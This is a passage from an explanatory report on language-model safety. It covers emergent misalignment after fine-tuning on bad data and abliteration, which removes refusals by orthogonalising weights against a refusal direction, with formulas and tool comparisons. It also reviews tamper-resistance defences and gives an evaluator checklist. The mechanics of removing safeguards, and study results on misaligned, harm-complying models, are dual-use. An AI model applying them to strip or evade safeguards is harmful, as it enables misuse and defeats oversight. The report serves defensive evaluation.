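*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, but to 20–26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. Small models therefore seem susceptible to emergent misalignment, even though they are fairly resistant to the insecure code used in the original experiment.

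All these datasets consist of deliberately bad answers written by language models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced the responsible features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a further objection, that training only on narrow data is unrealistic. Developers who use accurate, varied examples face much less risk than these experiments might suggest, but the risk is greater for those who generate thousands of answers with another model and check few of them.

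Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour also varied across test questions, and that activations recorded before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would elicit it. Testing a fine-tuned model on only a handful of questions is therefore unreliable.

### Protecting the model during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several protections while training Qwen2.5 7B on the four bad datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. Before this training, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned and 1.1% were incoherent.

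| Protection | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| System prompt requesting bad behaviour | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Penalty on changed token probabilities | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5% ordinary examples, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Adding an "evil" vector during training | 0.8% | 4.1% |

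Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Including these examples adds about 5% to the compute used for training, plus a one-off amount for scoring the candidates. They removed refusals from the selection because refusals made answers to general questions less coherent. The mixture therefore protects general conduct, and a developer who also wants to keep refusals has to add refusal examples and test refusals separately.

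The penalty on changed token probabilities is a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model, added to the training loss. It worked well here but can block learning that the developer wants. In one test, the model had to simplify expressions in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. It solved 30–38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning but at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic new task, answering questions in Faroese.

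The method in the last row of the table, which appears to give the best result, adds the unwanted vector to the activations during training so that the weights don't have to move in that direction themselves. The developer removes the vector afterwards. However, in a reinforcement-learning test on mathematics with a smaller Qwen model, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, while training with the vector left it at 66% or, at a higher strength, cut it to 38%. Random ordinary examples caused no loss of accuracy in that test. The system prompt in the third row works on a similar principle, because it accounts for the bad examples during training and is absent in use.

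Limiting how far the weights move also protects refusals. Guo and colleagues found that using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning cut Llama's harmful compliance from 75% to 2% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, but only from 71% to 45% after 5,000. RefusalGuard restricts the updates to preserve the activations involved in refusal, and reportedly kept refusals much better than ordinary LoRA while mathematics scores stayed competitive. Lowering the learning rate is easier and makes each update smaller. Schreiber and Goldstein used a much lower rate with GPT-4o and removed 76.5% of the misalignment while retaining 97.7% of the trained skill.

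Mixing in good data can leave a model misaligned under some prompts, which the table doesn't show. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25%. With the same prompt, a model trained on 20% insecure code had a rate of 22%. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly. Mixing in ordinary examples had apparently taught the models to misbehave in some contexts and not others.

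### Checks during training

A developer can save copies of the model during training and use one saved before the damage appears. Schreiber and Goldstein tried this on the seven runs in which training on insecure code had caused misalignment. By the last safe copy, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. With training on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after 39% of the learning on average, and no run reached 90% before it appeared.

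The task in these experiments was the bad behaviour itself, so the figures show how far it can be separated from its side effects, not how much of a useful skill a developer would give up. A copy also counted as safe if it was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code. With few test prompts, a copy could pass because the test was too weak to detect the change.

For the health service, running the 200 ordinary questions and 100 harmful requests on eight saved copies of the model means generating and judging 2,400 replies. That is a modest amount of work compared with dealing with a failed release. Since the developer uses these prompts to pick the best copy, the final test needs new prompts.

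A model's activations may give an earlier warning of misalignment than its replies. Wang and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder latent for dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This check requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which many developers won't have.

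### Repair afterwards

Lost refusals can be quick to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened refusals, Guo and colleagues brought harmful compliance back to zero with 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, they used 50. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, but one repaired Llama copy lost 11 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that refuses everything would also have zero harmful compliance, so the developer has to repeat the false-refusal test after a repair.

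Emergent misalignment can be reduced in a similar way. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. It is therefore better to use good examples from the same field as the data that caused the misalignment.

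Misalignment can persist even after a thorough repair. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With the coding system prompt, about 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, still more than in the original model. Developers therefore need to test a repaired model, like one trained on mixed data, with prompts that resemble the suspect training examples. If the health service's bad examples all came from an online enquiry form, the developer should test the model with both general and harmful questions laid out like entries in that form.

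## Judging a model whose refusals were removed by abliteration

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but abliteration is a deliberate edit to the weights that removes them without further training on examples. People may describe an abliterated model as the original model minus its refusals. To test that claim, an evaluator needs to know what the edit does to the weights and which side effects researchers have found.

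### From ablation to a permanent edit

Directional ablation removes the component along the refusal direction r̂ from the activations while the model runs, so it needs a hook. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights can have the same effect. The model's layers use weight matrices to compute what they add to the residual stream. For each such matrix W, the edit is

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

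The term r̂ᵀW contains the dot product of r̂ with each column of W. Multiplying r̂ by each dot product gives the part of the corresponding column that lies along r̂, which the edit subtracts. Every column is then orthogonal to r̂, so Arditi and colleagues call the method weight orthogonalisation.

If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a column of the matrix is (1, 2), their dot product is 2.2, so the column's component along r̂ is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r̂ because −0.32 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0. The matrix's output is a weighted sum of its columns, so if no column has a component along r̂, no output can have one.

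Suppose the matrix has a second column, (3, −1), which the edit turns into (2.4, −1.8). For an input of (2, 1), the original matrix gives 2 × (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (5, 3), and ablating r̂ from that output leaves (1.76, −1.32). The edited matrix gives 2 × (−0.32, 0.24) + (2.4, −1.8), which is also (1.76, −1.32).

The same holds for a whole model. Let x be the residual stream before a matrix adds to it, and t the input to that matrix. Ablating r̂ after the addition gives

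(x + Wt) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + W′t.

If x has no component along r̂, the right-hand side is x + W′t, which is what the edited model computes. The embedding matrix writes to the stream first, so editing it removes that component at the start. Editing every later matrix that writes to the stream, along with any constants the layers add, prevents the layers from adding it back.

The equivalence fails if the edit misses some of these matrices, or if the model rescales each entry of a layer's output before adding it to the stream. If rescaling doubles the second entry, (−0.32, 0.24) becomes (−0.32, 0.48), which has a component of about 0.19 along r̂. Four of the eight larger models in Young's 2026 study rescale outputs in this way, so the edit removed only part of the direction from them.

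An abliterated model runs in ordinary software, and its files need not mention the change. The original weights can't be recovered from the edited ones alone, because different original columns can become the same edited column. For example, (1.6, 2.8) also becomes (−0.32, 0.24). An evaluator who has the original weights can recognise the edit more easily, because a pure single-direction edit changes every column by a multiple of the same vector. The two columns in the example changed by −2.2r̂ and −1.0r̂. Rounding makes this pattern less exact, and some later methods leave a different one.

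### Harmful compliance after the edit

Arditi and colleagues tested edited Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used its classifier to count harmful replies. With their default system prompts, the unedited Llama 2 models complied with at most 0.5% of the requests and the unedited Qwen models with 7 to 9.5%. The table gives the rates after the edit.

| Edited model | Harmful compliance with the default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
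|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only calls it a helpful assistant. This wording does not fully explain the difference in compliance between the edited models, because giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its compliance only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 varied system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with an average of 30% of requests (standard deviation 23 points), and the edited Qwen 7B with 77% (standard deviation 6 points).

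The edited Llama 2 models could therefore still withhold harmful help when prompted to. A developer who puts such a model behind a fixed system prompt may get some protection from that prompt, but the right-hand column is the relevant one for anyone who has the weights.

### Capability and TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on all 13 models before and after the edit. Scores on MMLU, the science questions in ARC and the mathematics problems in GSM8K mostly changed by amounts that chance could explain. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose scores fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and from 56.8% to 54.8% on MMLU.

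By contrast, all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower after the edit on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. One question on the test is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B's answer disputed the premise and cited the lack of evidence. The edited version's answer included a caveat that there was no definitive proof, then gave possible reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic.

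Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Correcting a false premise and refusing a request both involve not giving users what they ask for, so they may share part of the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a smaller drop with their trained directions, which suggests that some of the damage comes from the method used to find the direction.

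### What later methods assume

Later methods fall into three groups according to what they assume about refusal.

- *One direction.* Some methods keep the assumption that a single direction controls refusal and try to limit the damage from removing it. They may first take out the part of the direction that harmless requests share, or restore the original size of the weights afterwards.
- *Several directions.* Other methods assume that the average difference between harmful and harmless requests captures only part of refusal, so they remove several directions. Each extra direction also removes something the model might use for other purposes.
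- *An optimised edit.* These methods do not assume any particular direction. They search for a change to the weights that makes a layer's outputs for harmful requests resemble its outputs for harmless ones, while leaving the harmless outputs alone. The result may fit the prompts used in the search too closely.

An optimised edit can change the weights in many more ways than a single-direction edit can, so it may remove more refusals even from a model in which one direction controls them. Its success therefore doesn't prove the assumption that more than one direction controls refusal. Several distinct directions can also control refusal in much the same way, as Joad and colleagues found.

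### Are newer models harder to edit?

The developer of one optimised method claimed that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models while his own method still works. Young tested this claim in 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models released 9 to 23 months apart. He applied three or four direction-based methods and the optimised one to each model, with the same limit on first-token divergence. WildGuard labelled the replies to 972 harmful prompts not used to make the edits.

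The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits, on average | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
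| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The differences range from −1 to +37 points after direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 after the optimised one. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well, because direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer model and the optimised edit did not. The larger Qwen pair counts against it, because the increase was bigger after the optimised edit.

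Some of the refusals that remain after editing reflect how often the original model refused. In the smaller Qwen pair, the gap in refusals after direction-based editing was almost the same as the gap between the originals. But the newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than its predecessor before editing and about the same afterwards, so the edits removed more refusals from the newer model.

The results of an edit can also depend on the random seed. When Young repeated his edits of the smaller Qwen pair with a second seed, one model's refusal rate changed by 25 points. After the optimised edit, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older model's with the first seed, but the two rates were equal with the second.

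He estimated from these repeats that the refusal rate after an edit has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points between runs. The difference between two separately edited models has a standard deviation of √2 × 9.2, or about 13 points. A difference has to exceed two standard deviations, or about 26 points, to stand out from this variation. Only 5 of the 16 differences for individual methods in the four larger pairs did.

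Even that count depends on an assumption about how much refusal rates vary between runs. They may vary less when they are close to 0 or 100%, and allowing for this left only one difference that stood out. Young had only ten repeated edits, all of small models, and could not tell from them which assumption was better. He made each edit of the larger models only once.

The results also depended on the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer model in the Gemma pair refused 49 points more often than the older one on 200 requests for malicious code, but 7 points less often on the 772 prompts from public test sets. The small average increase in the table obscures these opposite results.

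A failed edit can also be mistaken for a robust safeguard. One direction-based method left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90.1% of the harmful prompts, compared with 89.3% before the edit, while the optimised edit cut refusals to 0.6%. An evaluator who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the model resisted abliteration.

The models in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training, so Young's results can't isolate the effect of newer safety training. They also don't show the lowest refusal rate that someone could reach. Edited copies published by others refused 1.4% of the prompts for Qwen3.8 27B and 0.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B, compared with 14.0% and 10.8% for Young's best edits. The release date and method name are therefore poor guides to how often a particular copy will refuse.

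### How much capability the edit costs

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested which of four abliteration tools would run on each of 16 models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. He measured capability loss against the original on only three models, with a fourth as a separate case, so the study's evidence on side effects is much narrower than the figure of 16 suggests.

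Mathematics scores fell the most. Depending on the tool and model, the change on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, from about 71% to 52% (a relative drop of 26.5%). The gain could be chance, since each score had a standard error of more than a point. Mathematics may be especially sensitive because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones.

Averages concealed this range. Two of the tools lowered GSM8K scores by an average of only 0.1 and 0.3 points across the three models. A supplier could truthfully quote such an average while providing a copy that had lost much more.

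In Young's 2026 study, the average change across five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points among the 42 models in the main analysis. But one optimised edit of OLMo 2 32B lowered its score on a programming test by 13 points. Severe damage seems avoidable but not rare enough to ignore, so an evaluator has to check each benchmark as well as the average.

Edited models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. False refusals on 350 benign prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models.

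### Changed judgements on tasks without refusals

Capability tests can miss changes in how a model makes judgements. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, looked for such changes using a task with nothing to refuse. A model acting as a fund's research director read analysts' reports and a debate about a share, then bet on whether the price would rise or fall over the next week. It also stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision.

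Fafuła compared original and abliterated versions of two models, giving each the same reports and instructions. The task covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision. Each version made 5,400 decisions, for a total of 21,600, and none refused.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
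| Average stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both abliterated models were more optimistic about the same evidence. Their stated confidence moved in opposite directions, though the change in Gemma was tiny. The rise in optimism is the best-supported result because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. He chose the list of uncertainty words only afterwards, so the findings based on it need to be tested again.

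No version showed skill at forecasting prices, so the extra optimism did not come from better predictions. The abliterated Gemma did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse in weeks when it fell. The market rose by 15.4% over the weeks with settled results, so a simple comparison of profits could have made the edited model look like a better investor.

Fafuła tested only one abliterated copy of each model, both made by the same person. Given how much repeated edits vary, another copy might behave differently. Fafuła also had no control copy with a random edit of similar size, so it isn't clear whether the optimism comes from removing refusal in particular or from disturbing the weights at all. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues saw no sign that their edit changed a model's personality outside refusal, but a tendency of this size would be hard to notice without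 counting thousands of decisions.

Fafuła's work also shows that files other than the weights can easily distort a comparison. The abliterated Gemma came with an older chat template, which wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and escape characters. He discarded that run and repeated it with the original model's template. In an earlier pilot, he had compared two models whose makers had compressed the weights with different software. Those models often switched between betting on a rise and a fall when asked again, but most of this instability disappeared in the clean comparison.

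### Willingness and competence

A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to help. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, ingredients for a bath bomb. The reply contained no refusal, and a safety classifier correctly labelled it safe. Conversely, an edited Qwen 72B replied that it could not help with breaking into a laboratory's systems, then outlined how to do it.

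Harm depends on both willingness and competence:

share of requests that get useful harmful help = share answered × share of answers that would work.

Two abliterated models can have the same refusal rate but differ in how much effective help they give with harmful requests. In a hypothetical example, both models answer 90% of harmful requests, but 20% of the smaller model's answers would work, compared with 60% of the larger model's. The smaller model therefore gives working answers to 18% of the requests, and the larger model to 54%, three times as many.

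Young cites several studies that separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability to do the task. David and Gervais (2026) removed a single direction from a model and tested it on security tasks. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but the task score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues (2026) found that abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, though model size limited their success. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues used models trained to refuse harmless subjects, so they could check the answers that jailbreaks produced. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 92%.

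The 92% figure concerns jailbreaks and may not apply to abliteration, which often leaves general ability nearly intact. To estimate what an abliterated copy could do, it is therefore better to start from the original model's competence than from its refusal rate. Multiple-choice questions can measure some of that competence even in a model that refuses, but a model that recognises the right answer may still fail to produce a working plan.

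Removing refusals doesn't remove other effects of training. Young cites work by Ju-Chun Ko (2026) in which abliterated models still showed a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script users wrote in. A model advertised as "uncensored" may answer a political question and still give a slanted answer.

### A checklist for the evaluator

These checks are designed for an evaluator who has both the abliterated model and the exact version of the original it came from. Without the original, the evaluator can still use the tests to describe the model's behaviour but can't tell what the edit changed.

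1. **Identify the edit.** Ask who made it, from which version and by what type of method. Compare the weight files to see which matrices changed. Unexpected changes may mean that someone also fine-tuned the model or merged it with another.
2. **Match everything except the weights.** Check the tokeniser, configuration and precision of both models. Print the full text that each receives and compare it token by token, because a different chat template can look like an effect of the edit.
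3. **Vary the system prompt.** Test without one, with the original default and with the one the product will use. A low rate of harmful compliance with a single prompt says little about what other users could get from the weights.
4. **Use harmful prompts from several sources.** Report each source and topic separately. Include some private prompts, since the maker may have used public ones to choose the edit.
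5. **Look for refusals that should remain.** Include tasks the model can't do and questions with missing information.
6. **Sort the replies by what they contain.** Separate refusals, harmful help, harmless answers and broken text. Let replies run to their natural end, and have a person check a sample of the judges' labels.
7. **Test competence separately.** Compare the two models on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the harmful ones and have answers that can be checked. For the most dangerous subjects, leave the assessment to specialists with secure facilities.
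8. **Check for damage to the rest of the model.** Include mathematics with several steps, programming, and questions with false premises. Measure divergence over whole replies, not just the first token.
9. **Repeat some ordinary judgements from the intended use.** Give both models the same cases many times and compare their decisions, stated confidence and caution. For the health service, this could mean deciding whether described symptoms need urgent care, with a clinician's answers as the standard.
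10. **Limit the verdict to this copy.** Record a fingerprint of the files so that others can tell which copy passed. A new edit of the same model by the same method needs its own tests.

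## Testing whether safeguards survive modification

Anyone who downloads a model can abliterate or fine-tune it, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives them. A claim that a model is tamper-resistant means little unless it specifies who might modify the model, what resources they would have and what result would count as failure.

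### Stating a durability claim

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could be taught hazardous biology that their developers had left out of the training data. Both papers specify their test conditions, which differ considerably.

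| | Hossain and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and activations | Weights and activations |
| Data | Harmful or harmless examples, depending on the modification | 24,453 documents on the omitted subject |
| Budget | 40 tries at each of nine kinds of modification, for each model | Up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens |
| Failure | More harmful compliance, with a knowledge score at most 10% lower | More correct answers on the omitted subject |

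The limit on lost knowledge rules out modifications that badly damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so its harmful answers would probably have been little use. With the limit in place, all 21 models could still be made to score above 0.74 for harm on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1.

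The chance of removing a safeguard also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 40 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Computing power is often a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues' longest training runs took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and they point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Good data may be harder to get. The biology documents came from a project that reportedly spent over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions.

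### Training with the refusal direction suppressed

One defence trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. Every four training steps, they recompute the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because it moves as the weights change. They remove it from the activations for a share *p* of the harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. Training lowers

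p × (refusal loss without the direction) + (1 − p) × (refusal loss with it) + (loss on helpful answers).

To lower the first term, the model has to base its refusals on other signs of harm. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

Yu and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction in the finished models and sent them 400 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that received harmful replies. The middle column gives results for models trained on the same examples with the direction left in place.

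| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Suppressing the direction accounted for nearly all the protection in Llama and about three quarters of it in Mistral. In Gemma, most of the protection came from the extra refusal examples. The original Llama gave harmful replies to 10.4% of the requests without ablation, and ReFAT brought the ablated model back to that level.

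### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and repetitive. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary examples. Each long refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains why, in order to spread the signal over many tokens and directions.

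They abliterated the original and retrained models and measured refusals on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Usual refusals: before and after abliteration | Longer refusals: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100%, 20.7% | 100%, 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1%, 15.1% | 100%, 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8%, 13.6% | 100%, 96.7% |

Abliteration lowered refusal rates by at most 9.1 percentage points in models with longer refusals, compared with 78 to 80 points in models without them. With a second judge, Llama Guard 3, the last figure in the table was 89.3% instead of 96.7%. Both judges labelled replies as safe or unsafe, so they may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals. About 11% of the replies from the abliterated Llama with longer refusals were incoherent.

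The evidence for why the method works is weaker than the evidence that it works. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, and found that abliteration shrank it less in the retrained models. But after abliteration, the ordinary Llama had a larger distance than the retrained one (83 against 61) and yet refused far less often, so this distance can't be the whole explanation.

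### Making the direction hard to estimate

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to leave little difference between harmful and harmless activations, so that abliteration can't estimate a useful direction. Let m₁ and m₂ be the mean components of harmful and harmless requests along the estimated direction, and s₁² and s₂² their variances. INSEP trains an adapter to lower

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²).

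With means of 4.6 and −0.4 and variances of 1, d is 12.5. If training moves the means to 2.3 and 1.3, d falls to 0.5 and the two groups largely overlap. At each step, the method selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate and trains on those, so that the overlap doesn't depend on one choice of prompts.

Lowering d alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse. INSEP therefore also trains the adapter to reproduce the original model's refusals and its answers to benign requests, and to refuse even when a reply has begun with words of agreement. The model then has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in some other way. The study doesn't establish how the trained models do this, but as an illustration, harmful requests could have components of either 3 or −3, in equal numbers, while harmless ones stay near 0. Both means would be about 0, but a later layer could still separate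 the groups by the size of the component.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four kinds of weight edit and one method that changes only the start of the reply. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score across the five fell from 0.50 without a defence to 0.08 with INSEP. The study also combines harm and side effects in one score:

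(1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and share of benign requests not refused) × (share of MMLU score kept).

Directness is the share of replies that address the question. Averaged across the eight models, it was 0.80 with INSEP, 0.56 with the next best defence and 0.47 with no defence.

This score corrects for defences that look safe because they have broken the model. One method cut Llama 3.2 1B's harm to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of benign requests. Another cut Gemma 2 2B's harm to 0.007, but only 17% of its replies answered the question.

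These averages may overstate INSEP's advantage. Brugere and colleagues chose INSEP's training data through their own experiments but ran the rival defences on their published default settings. When they tuned the rivals' settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the best rival's score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP. The prompts used to make the edits also came largely from the same sources as INSEP's training prompts. The study did not test attacks that optimise a new direction against the defended model.

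Other methods misdirect the estimate instead of weakening it. Young cites one that plants a decoy signal in the model and reportedly cut the success rate of an automated weight edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

### Training against hostile fine-tuning

Defences against fine-tuning are meant to make harmful training less effective. In tamper-resistant training (TAR), the developer runs some steps of harmful fine-tuning on a temporary copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the same steps would do less harm, while also training it to keep its general abilities. Circuit breaking instead trains the model so that its activations for harmful text become perpendicular to what they were before, while those for benign text stay the same.

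These defences achieved little in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. The published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it also retained much less knowledge. The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. With four of the defences, average harm after malicious modification was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

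The budget had a large effect on the results. The Booster defence was designed for cases where only a small share of the fine-tuning data is harmful. In a test with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues allowed stronger fine-tuning, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. Booster may therefore suit a hosted fine-tuning service, which can limit and inspect what customers upload, but it offers little protection for weights that people can download.

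Protection against one kind of modification may not extend to another. Young cites a test of several defences against fine-tuning, in which a different kind of modification still succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. INSEP, which was designed to resist modifications other than fine-tuning, made little difference to harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

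### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by filtering text related to biological threats from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining set. In the full version, a small classifier then judged the remaining documents so that harmless biology articles could stay. A stricter version removed all the remaining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

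The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the omitted subject, over ten times as much as the models with post-training defences withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

Multiple-choice tests can make it hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge, because some answers can be guessed from the options. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the public biology questions in WMDP, while the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

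A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no defence held when the researchers combined different kinds of attack. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. Filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune towards harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on a small set of documents the way scientific facts do.

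If the health service used a model filtered this way, the model would know less about dangerous viruses but could still explain how to sedate someone secretly. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who starts from a finished chat model can't add it.

### What the defences cost

The table shows changes in the defended models before anyone tampers with them.

| Defence | False refusals | General knowledge |
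|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, three models | 3% to 2%, 8% to 12%, 11% to 11% | MMLU between 0.7 points lower and 0.4 higher |
| Longer refusals, three models | Not measured | MMLU 0.6 to 1.3 points lower |
| INSEP, Qwen2.5 7B | 5% to 6% | MMLU unchanged |
| TAR, Llama 3 8B | Not measured in this test | MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% |
| Pretraining filter | Not applicable, as the models had no chat training | No clear loss outside the filtered subject |

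Yu and colleagues measured false refusals on only 100 XSTest prompts, after training on 150 others from the same set, so ReFAT could cause more false refusals than they found. The false refusal rate rose from 8% to 12% in Mistral, and ordinary refusal training caused the same increase. About 8 points of TAR's loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Better settings can reduce such losses. Tuning Booster reduced the loss on MMLU-Pro from 14 points to 8 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

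Longer refusals also change the model's tone. When asked a forbidden question, the model briefly explains the topic before refusing, and Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this too wordy. Putting the refusal later might also reduce false refusals, as it did in one of Kim and Kim's models, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure this.

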